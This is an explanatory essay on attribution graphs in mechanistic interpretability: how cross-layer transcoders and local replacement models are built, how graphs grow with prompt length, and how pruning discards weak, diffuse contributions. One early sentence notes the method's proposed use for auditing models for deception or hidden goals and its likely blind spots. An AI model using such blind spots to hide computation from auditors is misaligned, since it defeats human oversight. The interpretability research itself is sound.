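# Weak, scattered contributions and accumulating reconstruction error in attribution graphs of long prompts

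## How an attribution graph is built, and what grows with the prompt

An attribution graph maps the steps a language model took to produce one output token on one prompt. Its nodes represent pieces of the input, units of internal computation that a person can often name, and the output. Each edge has a number that measures how strongly one node increased or decreased the value of another. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the effort to describe the inner workings of neural networks in terms people can understand. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the form discussed here in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), extending earlier work by Dunefsky and colleagues. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

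Both papers work with short prompts. On a long prompt, the graph can fail to explain the model's output for two reasons. The full graph is far too large to read, so researchers prune it, and pruning may remove many small contributions that matter together. The graph also describes an interpretable stand-in for parts of the model, and the stand-in's errors may add up over the tokens of the prompt. The method has been proposed for auditing models for deception or hidden goals, but Lindsey and colleagues warn that in its present form it would very likely miss important safety-relevant computation.

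### Tokens, layers and features

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words, special characters) and outputs new tokens one at a time. A token's place in the prompt is its position. At every position the model keeps a long vector of numbers, the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer adds its output to this vector. Attention layers move information between positions. Each contains several heads, and a head assigns a set of weights, its attention pattern, to the current position and every earlier one. It then copies transformed information from those positions in proportion to the weights. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work within a single position and pass its residual stream through a bank of artificial neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a score, or logit,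 for every possible next token, and then converts the scores into probabilities.

The running example is a prompt from Ameisen and colleagues. They gave "18L", a small 18-layer research model, the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model continued with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model had to assemble the acronym from the words. The prompt is eight tokens long because the tokenizer uses a separate "Caps Lock" token for the capital N. The output "DAG" is a single token.

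Individual neurons make poor nodes for a map of this computation. Most of them respond to several unrelated concepts, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore train a second network to represent the neurons' computation with different units, called features. Each feature is active on few inputs and often corresponds to something a person can name, such as the word "digital" or the act of naming a state capital. A transcoder is a network of this kind that is trained to replace one MLP layer. It takes the layer's input, activates a small number of features, and computes the layer's output from them.

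In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP output of that layer and of all later ones. With x for the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations there are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ) )

where W_enc is the encoder, a learned matrix, and JumpReLU is a function that returns zero up to a threshold and passes larger values through unchanged. The CLT's version of the MLP output at layer ℓ is then a sum over the features of that layer and all earlier layers,

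ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) · a(1) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

with a separate decoder matrix W_dec for each pair of layers. Training minimizes the squared difference between ŷ and the true output y, plus a penalty on active features. The penalty levels off as a feature's activation rises, so it behaves roughly like a charge per active feature.

A CLT that could use more features at once would reproduce the MLP layers more closely but give a less readable graph. The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for 18L had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Their largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

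Cross-layer features also shorten the chains readers must follow. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT collapsed them all into features at layer 1, which is easier to read but less accurate. The per-layer graph also contained a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other, and if the original model works that way, the CLT graph doesn't show it.

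### The local replacement model

Replacing every MLP layer with the CLT gives what Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model. It imitates the original rather weakly. For 18L, its most likely next token matched the original's on half of a test set of prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Errors at one layer distort the input to the next, and the CLT was not trained on such distorted inputs.

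To get an exact match, the researchers give up generality and rewrite the model for one prompt at a time. As *Circuit Tracing* sets out, this local replacement model still uses CLT features in place of the MLP neurons, but it takes its attention patterns from the original model's run on that prompt. It does the same with the normalization denominators, the numbers by which the model rescales the residual stream before each layer. Finally, it adds an error term at every combination of position and layer:

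e = y − ŷ

Suppose the true MLP output at some position and layer is (3.0, −1.0) and the CLT produces (2.6, −0.7). The error term is (0.4, −0.3), and adding it back restores the true output. Doing this at every position and layer makes all activations and logits equal those of the original model.

The match holds by construction, so it isn't evidence that the CLT found the right mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues compare the situation to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but diverges from it elsewhere. This is because the local replacement model adds the missing (0.4, −0.3) as a constant error term that no feature can influence, while in the original model it came from some computation on the prompt and would change if the prompt changed.

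Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information moved from one position to another but not why the model attended there. In the DAG example, the word "National" has hardly any influence on the output, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it contributes mainly by influencing attention patterns. Their clearest example of this failure is a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to features on the correct option but leaves out how the model recognized 1945 as correct. Such omissions occur at any prompt length, and neither better pruning nor a more accurate CLT would fix them.

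### Nodes and edges

The attribution graph is the graph of linear effects inside the local replacement model. It has four types of node:

- Input nodes, one for the embedding of each prompt token.
- Feature nodes, one for each active feature at each position. A feature that is active at five positions gives five nodes.
- Error nodes, one for each layer and position. They have outgoing edges and no incoming ones, so a path traced backward from the output stops when it reaches one.
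- Output nodes, for the likeliest next tokens. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, an open-source implementation of the method, take either the top ten or as many as make up 95% of the probability, whichever is fewer.

An edge runs from a source s to a target t, and when s is a feature its weight is

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the source's activation on this prompt, and w(s→t) is the linear weight from source to target, which is how much one unit of the source's activation adds to the target's input. To find w, one follows the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder along every route through the residual stream and attention heads that doesn't pass through another MLP layer or feature, and adds up the results. A route through an attention head includes the head's attention weight on the source's position as a factor. For input and error nodes,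 the embedding or error vector replaces the decoder vectors, and the factor a(s) is dropped.

Adding up routes is legitimate only because everything along them is linear. An ordinary transformer has nonlinear steps in its MLP layers, in the computation of attention patterns and in normalization. The transcoder features bridge over the MLP layers, and the other two sets of values stay fixed for the prompt. What remains between one feature and the next is addition and multiplication by constants. A target's pre-activation h(t), meaning the value that goes into its JumpReLU, is therefore exactly the sum of its incoming edges:

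h(t) = Σ A(s→t), over all sources s at earlier layers and at the same or earlier positions

In the DAG graph, features for the word "Digital" push up features for "say D" at the last position. Together with matching features for "Analytics" and "Group", these contribute to a "say DAG" feature and through it to the output. The CLT has three "Digital" features active here, each specialized in different capitalizations or contexts of the word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that their activations are 4, 2 and 1 and their weights to one "say D" feature are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. The three edges are then 2.0, 1.2 and 0.8, which sum to 4.0. If another feature contributes −0.6 and an error node contributes 0.3, the pre-activation is 3.7, and with a threshold of 3.5 the feature activates at 3.7. Without the error node, the pre-activation would be 3.4 and the feature would be inactive, so whether it activates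 depends on the edge that a ranking by size would put last.

### How the graph grows

Each new token adds active features and error nodes to the graph. At the average rate for 18L, the eight-token acronym prompt has about 700 feature nodes, 136 error nodes (one per token at each of the model's 17 MLP layers) and eight input nodes. Hanna and colleagues point out that the number of feature nodes grows in proportion to the length of the prompt. The number of possible edges between features grows roughly with the square of the length, because a feature at a late position can receive input from features at every earlier position.

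The following figures apply if Haiku's average of 235 active features per token holds at every prompt length. The edge figures also require active features to be spread evenly over many layers, so that in about half of all feature pairs the source is at an earlier layer than the target.

| Prompt length (tokens) | Feature nodes, Haiku | Possible edges between features, Haiku | Error nodes, 18L |
|---|---|---|---|
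| 10 | 2,350 | 1.5 million | 170 |
| 100 | 23,500 | 140 million | 1,700 |
| 1,000 | 235,000 | 14 billion | 17,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.35 million | 1.4 trillion | 170,000 |

The top row is consistent with Ameisen and colleagues' remark that even short prompts can produce millions of edges. In the lower rows, the graph becomes too large to store conveniently. A full table of connections among 23,500 features takes about 2.2 gigabytes at four bytes per entry, and one for 2.35 million features takes about 22 terabytes. In practice, tools avoid building the whole graph. The PyPI page for one version of the *circuit-tracer* library gives a default limit of 7,500 feature nodes, which a 32-token prompt would reach at Haiku's density.

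The difficulty is somewhat smaller than raw counts suggest. Lindsey and colleagues often found the same feature active at many neighbouring positions with similar edges in and out, so much of the growth is repetition. In their pruned graphs, the final position typically had nodes at all layers, while earlier positions had nodes mostly at early layers, as if the model extracted what it needed from the prompt in early layers and did the remaining computation at the final position. Neither observation comes from a prompt of thousands of tokens, but if long prompts behave the same way, most of the millions of extra nodes have little to do with the output token.

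### Where the method has failed so far

The researchers estimate that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is difficult to quantify precisely. They built the tool and chose the prompts themselves, and they do not break the estimate down by prompt length. It is better read as a rough success rate for short prompts than as a forecast for long ones.

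*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* also lists long prompts among the cases where the method fails to provide insight, for two reasons. The first is an engineering limit, since the team had not scaled the method beyond about a hundred tokens as of March 2025. The second, which they regard as fundamental, is that long prompts can produce more complicated graphs with more steps. One of their researchers could need over an hour to understand a single graph, and they say that understanding can be entirely out of reach for longer or more complex prompts.

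The paper lists long internal reasoning chains separately from long prompts, and says that for these chains the tracing methods "lose information at each step, and these errors compound". Each step is a link in a chain of computation, such as getting from Dallas to Texas or from Texas to Austin. A short prompt can require many steps, while a very long one may require only one or two, for instance when its first page states the answer plainly. The passage therefore supports the claim that errors accumulate with the depth of reasoning, but separate evidence is needed to establish whether they also accumulate over positions in the prompt.

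Several other entries on the list have some bearing on long prompts:

- Some reasoning has no single crux token. A graph explains one output token, and when an argument runs over sentences or paragraphs it is often unclear which token to explain.
- Prompts with obscure entities or obfuscated language activate few learned features, and error nodes dominate the graph.
- Questions about why a model did not do something, such as refuse a request, turn on inactive features, which the graph leaves out by default.
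- When the output copies a word from earlier in the prompt, the graph shows one edge from that word to the output and nothing else.

Other groups have since run into error nodes when replicating the method on open models. In a joint review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind report that the replications generally produced sensible graphs and recovered many of the original findings, but that in many cases error nodes are so prevalent that they block the tracing of important circuits. Neither this finding nor the original estimate of one in four is broken down by prompt length.

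### The argument to be tested

The growth in the table and the failures on the list suggest an argument that attribution graphs must get worse as prompts get longer. It has four premises, the last of which is meant to follow from the others:

1. Longer prompts spread the influence on an output token more thinly, over more positions and features.
2. Pruning discards thinly spread influence, because it keeps the nodes and edges that rank highest one by one.
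3. Reconstruction error adds up over positions, since every position has its own error nodes.
4. The graph that survives therefore explains less of the model's behaviour.

The claim that influence is spread over many weak contributions seems the most doubtful at first. A model that answers a question about a long document may draw on a single sentence, in which case the other positions add nodes but hardly any influence. Pruning keeps enough nodes to account for a set share of the total influence, so if each node contributed little, it could in principle keep more of them, though the graph would then be too large to read. Errors at different positions may point in different directions and partly cancel. And a graph that accounts for a smaller share of the influence could still include the few features on which the output depends, so the missing influence might do no harm.

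## When behaviour depends on many weak contributions

Testing whether longer prompts spread influence more thinly requires a definition of thin spread and a way to measure it. Take one output token and the sources that act on it, such as features or input tokens. Write c(s) for the amount, in logits, that source s adds to the token's lead over the runner-up. The amount may be negative. A group's net contribution is the sum of these amounts, in which opposites cancel, and its gross contribution is the sum of their absolute values, in which they don't. A source's share is its part of the gross contribution of all sources:

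p(s) = |c(s)| / Σ |c|

A group's contributions are diffuse if every member has a small share, say 5% or less, and the group's net contribution is larger than the lead. No single member comes close to deciding the output, but without the group the model would have produced a different token.

The corresponding quantity in an attribution graph is a node's influence, its share of the effect on the output over all paths. The calculation uses absolute edge weights, so positive and negative effects add up instead of cancelling.

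### Two measures of concentration

The cumulative curve ranks the sources from largest share to smallest and plots the sum of the first k shares against k. A steep curve that soon flattens means that a few sources dominate. The effective number of contributors condenses the shares into a single figure:

N_eff = 1 / Σ p(s)²

With ten equal shares of 0.1, the squares sum to 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 and the effective number is 10. The curve is a straight line, and covering 80% of the influence takes eight sources. With a thousand equal shares of 0.001, the squares sum to 0.001, the effective number is 1,000, and covering 80% takes 800 sources.

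The effective number can be low even when a long tail of weak nodes holds half of the influence. Suppose one node has 50% of the influence and 500 others have 0.1% each. The effective number is about 4, the same as for four equal nodes, because squaring the shares makes the small ones almost vanish. Only the curve shows the tail, since it reaches 50% at the first node but doesn't reach 80% until node 301.

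Both measures also depend on what counts as one source. Counting features gives a higher number than counting positions, and counting positions gives a higher number than counting paragraphs, the unit for which *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) computes attribution shares. The number of sources can also rise while the fraction falls. If half of the tokens matter in an 8,000-token prompt and a tenth of them matter in a 128,000-token prompt, the number that matter grows from 4,000 to 12,800. The premise is about the number, because a reader has to look at nodes one by one.

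### Four cases with identical shares

Suppose a token leads the runner-up by 2 logits, and we study twenty contributions to that lead, each either +0.25 or −0.25. Their effective number is 20 regardless of why the influence is spread across them. The table gives the token's lead after removing some or all of them from the original model. In the first three rows, all twenty are positive and add up to 5, so without them the token would trail by 3.

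| The twenty contributions | Remove one | Remove nineteen | Remove all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Come from twenty positions | 1.75 | −2.75 | −3 |
| Come from near-duplicate features at one position | 1.75 | −2.75 | −3 |
| Are redundant, so that any one suffices | 2 | 2 | −3 |
| Oppose each other, ten against ten | 1.75 or 2.25 | 1.75 or 2.25 | 2 |

A document's tone is an example of contributions spread over many positions. If a story is gloomy throughout, deleting one gloomy word hardly affects how a model continues it, but rewriting the whole story in a cheerful voice changes the continuation. Each removal in the table causes the same loss of 0.25, but a feature with a threshold can stop producing any output after a small loss of input.

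Near-duplicate features give the same numbers for a different reason. The transcoder for 18L had three features for the word "Digital", and a transcoder with more features might have had twenty. Deleting the word from the prompt would remove them all and leave the token trailing by 3, whereas deleting one position in the gloomy story lowers the margin by 0.25. The effective number for "Digital" is 1 when counted by position. The spread comes from how training divided a concept among features, and merging the near-duplicates removes it.

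Redundancy is harder to recognize from a graph. Suppose a prompt states twenty times that a meeting is on Tuesday, and one attention head copies the day from all twenty places with a weight of 1/20 each. If someone deletes one statement, the head's weights must still sum to one, so the other nineteen rise to 1/19 and the head supports the answer as strongly as before. If only one statement remained, it would receive all the weight. The local replacement model, however, keeps the attention pattern fixed, so removing nineteen statements there takes away 4.75 logits, as in the first row of the table. Distinguishing redundancy from diffuse contributions requires joint ablation, which means removing several sources together in the original model.

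Opposing contributions do not meet the definition because they cancel out. A product review with ten compliments and ten complaints may leave a model's verdict unchanged. Each side still has an effect, since removing all the complaints would raise the lead from 2 to 4.5. Influence counts both sides in full, so a graph of this prompt looks as busy as a graph of the gloomy story.

Redundancy causes problems for leave-one-out attribution, which scores a piece of the prompt by how much the probability of the response drops without it. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) shows this by adding near-duplicate passages and repeated instructions to prompts. *Cited but Unused* (2026) uses leave-one-out scores to try to tell whether a model took a claim from a retrieved passage or from memory. It measures accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the score ranks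 a random pair of cases correctly, where 0.5 is chance. Leave-one-out scores had an AUROC between 0.541 and 0.667 across six models. Removing the whole context did better, at 0.619 to 0.751. ContextCite, a method that removes random combinations of passages 64 times per claim, reached only 0.507 on the one model reported. The paper's explanation is that the model can often produce the same claim from its other sources or from memory, so the drop is small whichever source the claim came from.

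### Evidence from the text of prompts

Most of the evidence on the premise comes from experiments in which researchers add, mask, delete or regenerate passages of text and record what the model does. This evidence supports the premise for prompts that repeat one kind of evidence many times. When a single passage holds the answer, extra text seems to have little influence.

The clearest support comes from prompts made of examples. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 yes-or-no answers typical of some persona, for instance a psychopathic one. They then measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in the same persona. They found that the log-odds of such an answer after N examples follow

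log-odds = b + γ · N^(1−α)

Here b is the starting point, which is negative for a persona that the model rarely adopts, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α makes later examples count for less. The probability follows an S-shaped curve and passes 50% at N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)) examples. Predictions on held-out data correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98, averaged over five persona datasets. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses the same form for a task in which a model must infer a hidden structure from its context. Evidence again accumulates ever more slowly, and there is a tipping point.

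With invented values of b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the tipping point is 16 examples, and 64 examples give a probability of 98.2%. Removing one of the 64 lowers it to 98.1%, and removing all of them lowers it to 1.8%. If the examples matter equally, each has a share of 1/16 at the tipping point and 1/64 when there are 64, so the effective number grows in proportion to the number of examples. The examples are also partly redundant, since half of the 64 would still give 84%.

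Bigelow and colleagues built these prompts so that every example points the same way. That design alone makes it likely that the examples contribute about equally. Their curve shows average behaviour at each prompt length, not how much any single example contributes.

In a more natural test, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, had models read long political texts and compared their survey answers before and after. With two conservative books, the share of changed answers generally rose as the models read more, from 5,000 to 20,000 to 80,000 tokens. With two progressive books, changes appeared early or not at all.

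To test whether particular sentences caused the shift in stance, Geng and colleagues masked the 10 to 200 sentences closest in meaning to the survey topic. Grok 4 changed its stance in 90% of cases after reading the full conservative texts, and still in 90% with 200 sentences masked. They conclude that the shift comes more from the broad framing of the text than from specific passages, which would make the effect diffuse.

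In the second condition, Grok 4 read only the 50 most relevant sentences and also changed its stance in 90% of cases. Ten sentences were enough for 77%. The effect survives the loss of the relevant sentences and also arises from those sentences alone, so it fits the table's row for redundancy better than the row for twenty positions. The results on progressive texts fit less neatly, since masking 200 sentences left Grok 4 with a shift of 53%, against 83% with 100 masked. DeepSeek-V3.1 shifted so rarely that its percentages rest on a few cases. Its 16.7% on the unmasked conservative texts is five out of thirty, from three texts and ten topics.

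The best-known evidence that a few sentences dominate comes from text that a model writes for itself. Reasoning models produce a long trace before answering, and each sentence becomes context for those after it. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, and these twenty traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

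For each sentence, they had the model finish the trace 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from the point just before it, where the model would usually write a different sentence. They discarded replacements that meant nearly the same as the original. The sentence's importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of final answers, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ. If, say, 90% of the continuations reach the right answer with the sentence and 40% without it, and all the others give the same wrong answer, the divergence is 0.75.

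Sentences that plan, express doubt or backtrack had higher average importance than those that recall facts or calculate. The first group made up about 30% of all sentences and the second about 53%. In one trace, the model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until it proposed in sentence 13 to convert the number to decimal first. Expected accuracy rose sharply at that sentence, and the model reached the right answer, 19.

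This is good evidence that strong anchors exist, but the design could hardly have detected diffuse contributions. With 100 continuations on each side and an accuracy near 50%, the difference between two accuracies has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. If each of 144 sentences raised accuracy by 0.3 points, together they would raise it by 43 points, but each effect would be too small to detect. The averages by sentence type also don't show how much of the total importance belongs to the top few sentences.

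Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not fully deal with redundancy. Later sentences may be overdetermined, meaning that several routes or independent causes would each have produced them. A sentence can then score close to zero because another sentence would have had the same effect without it. Bogdan and colleagues also warn that the estimates become unreliable when few replacements, for example fewer than ten, differ in meaning from the original.

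Leave-one-out studies of prompts also tend to find attributions concentrated on a few sources. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, cite earlier work that often found this. In their own test, they gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct twelve short news items and asked what colour a certain coating turns when heated. The seventh item contained the answer, and removing it lowered the probability of the model's response the most. This result was almost guaranteed because only one item was relevant, and they describe the experiment as a minimal proof of concept.

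Their theory assumes a property called stability, which implies, among other things, that the squares of the pieces' first-order effects add up to no more than a constant, however long the prompt is. This bound limits the number of strong contributors but allows any number of weak ones, if they are weak enough. If the constant is 1, at most 100 tokens can have an effect of 0.1 or more, even in a prompt of a million tokens. But 10,000 tokens with an effect of 0.01 each also satisfy this bound, since their squares sum to 1, and to first order their effects add up to 100.

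Converting leave-one-out scores into shares allows the two measures of concentration to be applied, but it can lose information. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) sets negative scores to zero and divides the positive ones by their sum. It then counts a passage as support for the response if its share is at least 1/k, where k is the number of passages. Setting negative scores to zero makes passages that oppose the response look the same as passages with no effect. When the passages have almost equal influence, tiny differences decide which ones count as support.

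### Evidence from inside the model

Experiments on text cannot show how many features produce an effect, because one sentence may activate thousands of features, and a thousand sentences may all contribute to a single feature at the last position. The studies of model internals mostly measure something other than transcoder features, and none counts the influential features on one task at several prompt lengths.

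A persona seems likely to be a case of diffuse influence, because a manner of speaking shows in many words at once. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures persona along one direction in a model's activations, which runs from the default helpful assistant to characters such as hermits and ghosts. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, three open models stayed near the assistant end while helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical conversations about AI.

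*The Assistant Axis* concludes that a response's position on the axis depends mostly on the latest user message, though that message itself depends on the conversation so far. The content of the message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the response had moved from the previous one. This analysis counts against reading the drift as slow accumulation over the whole conversation. A long conversation can drift without its early turns having much direct influence on the current token. The study does not address whether the influence of the latest message spreads over many of its tokens.

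One reason to expect many weak contributions is that an attention head's weights at each position sum to one, so spreading attention over more candidates leaves less for each. Bogdan and colleagues give the illustrative example of a trace in which two prominent sentences receive 50% of the attention each early on, and ten receive 10% each later. The effective number would rise from 2 to 10. They treat this dilution as a possible distortion of their attention scores.

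They also found "receiver heads", which repeatedly focus attention on particular sentences. Removing the 512 heads that concentrate attention most, out of the model's 1,920, reduced its accuracy from 64% to 28%, while removing 512 other heads from the same layers reduced it to 37%. The attention a sentence received from receiver heads was only weakly related to its measured effect on later sentences, with an average rank correlation of 0.22, so attention is a poor substitute for influence.

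*RedKnot* (2026), which describes a system for running models on long prompts more efficiently, measures the smallest fraction of tokens that covers 99% of the attention in selected layers. As prompts grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, this fraction fell on every task, and it fell most where a few retrieved passages held the answer. Because the prompts grew sixteenfold, this trend counts against the premise only if the fraction fell to a sixteenth or less of its starting value. If it fell by less, attention reached more tokens in longer prompts, as the premise says.

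Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) used attribution graphs to study retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, they built graphs with transcoders for LLaMA-3 8B Instruct on three sets of questions that require combining several passages. For each set, they compared 500 correct answers with 500 wrong ones. They added up the features at each token position, so the final graphs connect tokens.

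The study measured concentration by the highest PageRank score in each graph. A node scores high if it receives strong connections from other high-scoring nodes, so a high maximum means that one hub dominates. Graphs of correct answers had lower maxima, longer paths and denser connections than graphs of wrong answers. Influence was therefore more evenly spread when the model answered correctly, perhaps because these questions cannot be answered from one passage. A second model, Qwen-3 8B, gave similar results.

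Guo and colleagues retrieved the same amount of text for every question and compared right answers with wrong ones rather than long prompts with short ones, so the comparison does not test the premise directly. Graph size may also contribute to the difference. PageRank scores sum to one over all nodes, so a graph with more tokens tends to have a lower maximum, and correct answers may have come with longer written reasoning. Because the graphs merge all features at a position, near-duplicate features cannot inflate the spread, but the graphs also do not show how many features were involved. If the pattern also holds for individual features, a pruned graph of fixed size would leave out more of the explanation for a correct answer than for a wrong one.

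## What pruning keeps and what it discards

When influence is thinly spread, the loss from pruning depends on the rule for choosing which nodes to keep. The standard rule, from *Circuit Tracing*, ranks nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for 80% of the total influence. It then prunes the edges among the remaining nodes in a similar way, with a threshold of 98%. Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary and set them by hand to preserve important paths while keeping graphs small enough to read. Hanna and colleagues made the same values the defaults in *circuit-tracer*, so graphs built with the tool use them unless the user changes them.

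### How the algorithm computes influence

The algorithm starts from a table of edge weights with a row for each target node and a column for each source. It replaces every weight with its absolute value and divides each row by its sum, so each node's inputs add up to 1. In the resulting matrix A, A(t, s) is the share of t's gross input that comes directly from s.

Most nodes also act on the output through other nodes. Multiplying A by itself gives the strength of all two-step paths, where the strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. Higher powers give longer paths, and the influence matrix adds them all up:

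B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Here I is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because edges run only from earlier layers to later ones, which limits path length. A node's influence is its entry in the output token's row of B. If the graph has several output nodes, the algorithm averages their rows, weighting each row by its token's probability.

A small graph with invented numbers shows the calculation. The output "DAG" receives 3 from a "say DAG" feature and −1 from a feature that favours a closing bracket, which gives shares of 0.75 and 0.25. The "say DAG" feature receives 2 from a "say D" feature and 0.5 from an error node, which gives shares of 0.8 and 0.2. The "say D" feature receives all its input from the token "Digital", and the bracket feature from the token "(".

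| Node | Shares on the way to the output | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| "say DAG" feature | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| "say D" feature | 0.8 × 0.75 | 0.60 |
| "Digital" token | 1 × 0.8 × 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Bracket feature | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "(" token | 1 × 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Error node | 0.2 × 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Total | | 2.60 |

The algorithm goes down this list and keeps nodes as long as the running total is at most 80% of the sum. The top three nodes add up to 1.95, or 75% of the 2.60 sum. A fourth would bring the total to 85%, so the published pseudocode stops at three. Some later implementations also keep the node that crosses the threshold.

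The edge step then recomputes all shares and influences on the remaining nodes. It scores each edge by multiplying the source's share of the target's input by the target's influence, and keeps the highest-scoring edges up to 98% of the total score. Each node's input shares must again add up to 1, so the shares of the remaining inputs increase to make up for the discarded ones. In the example, the "say DAG" feature now supplies 100% of the output's input instead of 75%. The 98% therefore refers only to the influence left after the first step.

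Edge pruning can leave a feature without any visible cause. If the edge scores add up to 2.5, the discarded 2% amounts to 0.05, which is enough to remove every input of five features with an influence of 0.01 each. Features that draw on hundreds of weak edges are most at risk, since those edges rank last. With the default thresholds, Ameisen and colleagues typically keep about a tenth of the nodes but only a five-hundredth of the edges, and they note that the exact figures are sensitive to prompt length.

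### Why 80% of influence is not 80% of the output

The shares of the output's direct input add up to 1, but the influences in the example add up to 2.60 because the sum counts each path once at every node it crosses. The path from "Digital" has a strength of 0.6 and is counted at three nodes, so it adds 1.8 to the sum.

Influence can also be described as a random walk that starts at the output and steps backward, choosing each input with a probability equal to its share. A node's influence is the probability that the walk passes through it, and the total influence is the average number of steps. Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length of 2.3 for a graph built with a CLT and 3.7 for one built with per-layer transcoders. The total from which the algorithm keeps 80% therefore counts each unit of effect on the output about two to four times.

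How much of the example graph survives pruning depends on the measure. The three surviving nodes hold 75% of the total influence, but the only complete path among them carries 60% of the effect on the output. When signs are included, the full graph adds 3 − 1 = 2 to the output's logit and the pruned graph adds 3, which is 150% of the original. Ameisen and colleagues say that their thresholds correspond to a percentage of lost influence only "very roughly speaking". Elsewhere they make the stronger claim that pruning reduces the behaviour explained by only 20%.

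Because a path is counted once for each feature on it, pruning is more likely to drop diffuse contributions when the rest of the computation is deep. Suppose an output gets half of its input from a chain of seven similar features, each activating the next, and the other half directly from 500 features with an influence of 0.1% each. Counting only features, the chain contributes 7 × 50% = 350% and the weak features 50%, for a total of 400%. The chain alone exceeds the 80% cutoff of 320%, so the rule drops all 500 weak features even though they supply half of the output's input. If a CLT collapses the chain into a single feature, the total is 100% and the rule keeps that feature and 300 of the weak ones, although the weak features' effect on the output is the same in both graphs.

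### What the thresholds cost on a short prompt

Ameisen and colleagues pruned one graph at four node thresholds. The graph's prompt was another fictional acronym, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG". They measured each pruned graph's completeness score, which averages how much of each node's input comes from nodes other than error nodes, and counted pruned nodes as errors. The last column of the table, calculated from the other figures, gives the average share of total influence held by the nodes that each looser threshold adds.

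| Node threshold | Nodes | Completeness | Average influence of the added nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 | 2.6% |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 | 0.36% |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 | 0.12% |
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 | 0.05% |

Relatively few nodes hold most of the influence on this prompt, and many others hold a little each. Reducing the pruning threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes, over 40% of the graph, and lowers completeness by 4 points. Reducing it from 0.9 to 0.8 removes another 82 nodes and lowers completeness by 13 points, although those nodes hold on average little more than a tenth of a percent of the influence each. The default threshold therefore already discards many nodes whose loss is noticeable only when added together.

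The prompt is about as favourable to pruning as possible because it has a handful of relevant words and the answer depends on the initials of two of them.

### How different pruning rules respond to length

Whether pruning discards more on long prompts depends on what the rule holds constant. A cumulative threshold keeps a fixed share of the influence, so the graph can grow. A fixed cut-off removes every node or edge below a certain strength, however many there are. A node budget limits the size of the graph, so the share of influence it retains can fall.

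The table applies an example of each rule to three invented distributions. The first has ten nodes with 8% of the influence each and two hundred with 0.1% each. The other two divide the influence equally, one among a thousand nodes and the other among ten thousand.

| Rule | 10 nodes at 8%, 200 at 0.1% | 1,000 equal nodes | 10,000 equal nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative threshold of 80% | 10 nodes, 80% of influence | 800 nodes, 80% | 8,000 nodes, 80% |
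| Cut-off at 0.5% per node | 10 nodes, 80% | No nodes, 0% | No nodes, 0% |
| Budget of 100 nodes | 100 nodes, 89% | 100 nodes, 10% | 100 nodes, 1% |

With the first distribution, the cumulative threshold keeps the ten strong nodes and drops all two hundred weak ones. The weak nodes together hold 20% of the influence, two and a half times as much as any node it keeps. Their influence scores are the same whether they all push the output in one direction or half of them oppose the other half. In the first case the pruned graph leaves out the largest single cause of the output, but in the second it leaves out almost nothing because the effects cancel.

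The loss also depends on whether nodes are grouped before or after pruning. Ameisen and colleagues group related features into "supernodes" by hand, after pruning, to make a graph readable. If someone grouped the two hundred weak nodes before pruning, the group would rank first with 20%. Instead, pruning ranks the nodes individually and removes them before anyone can group them.

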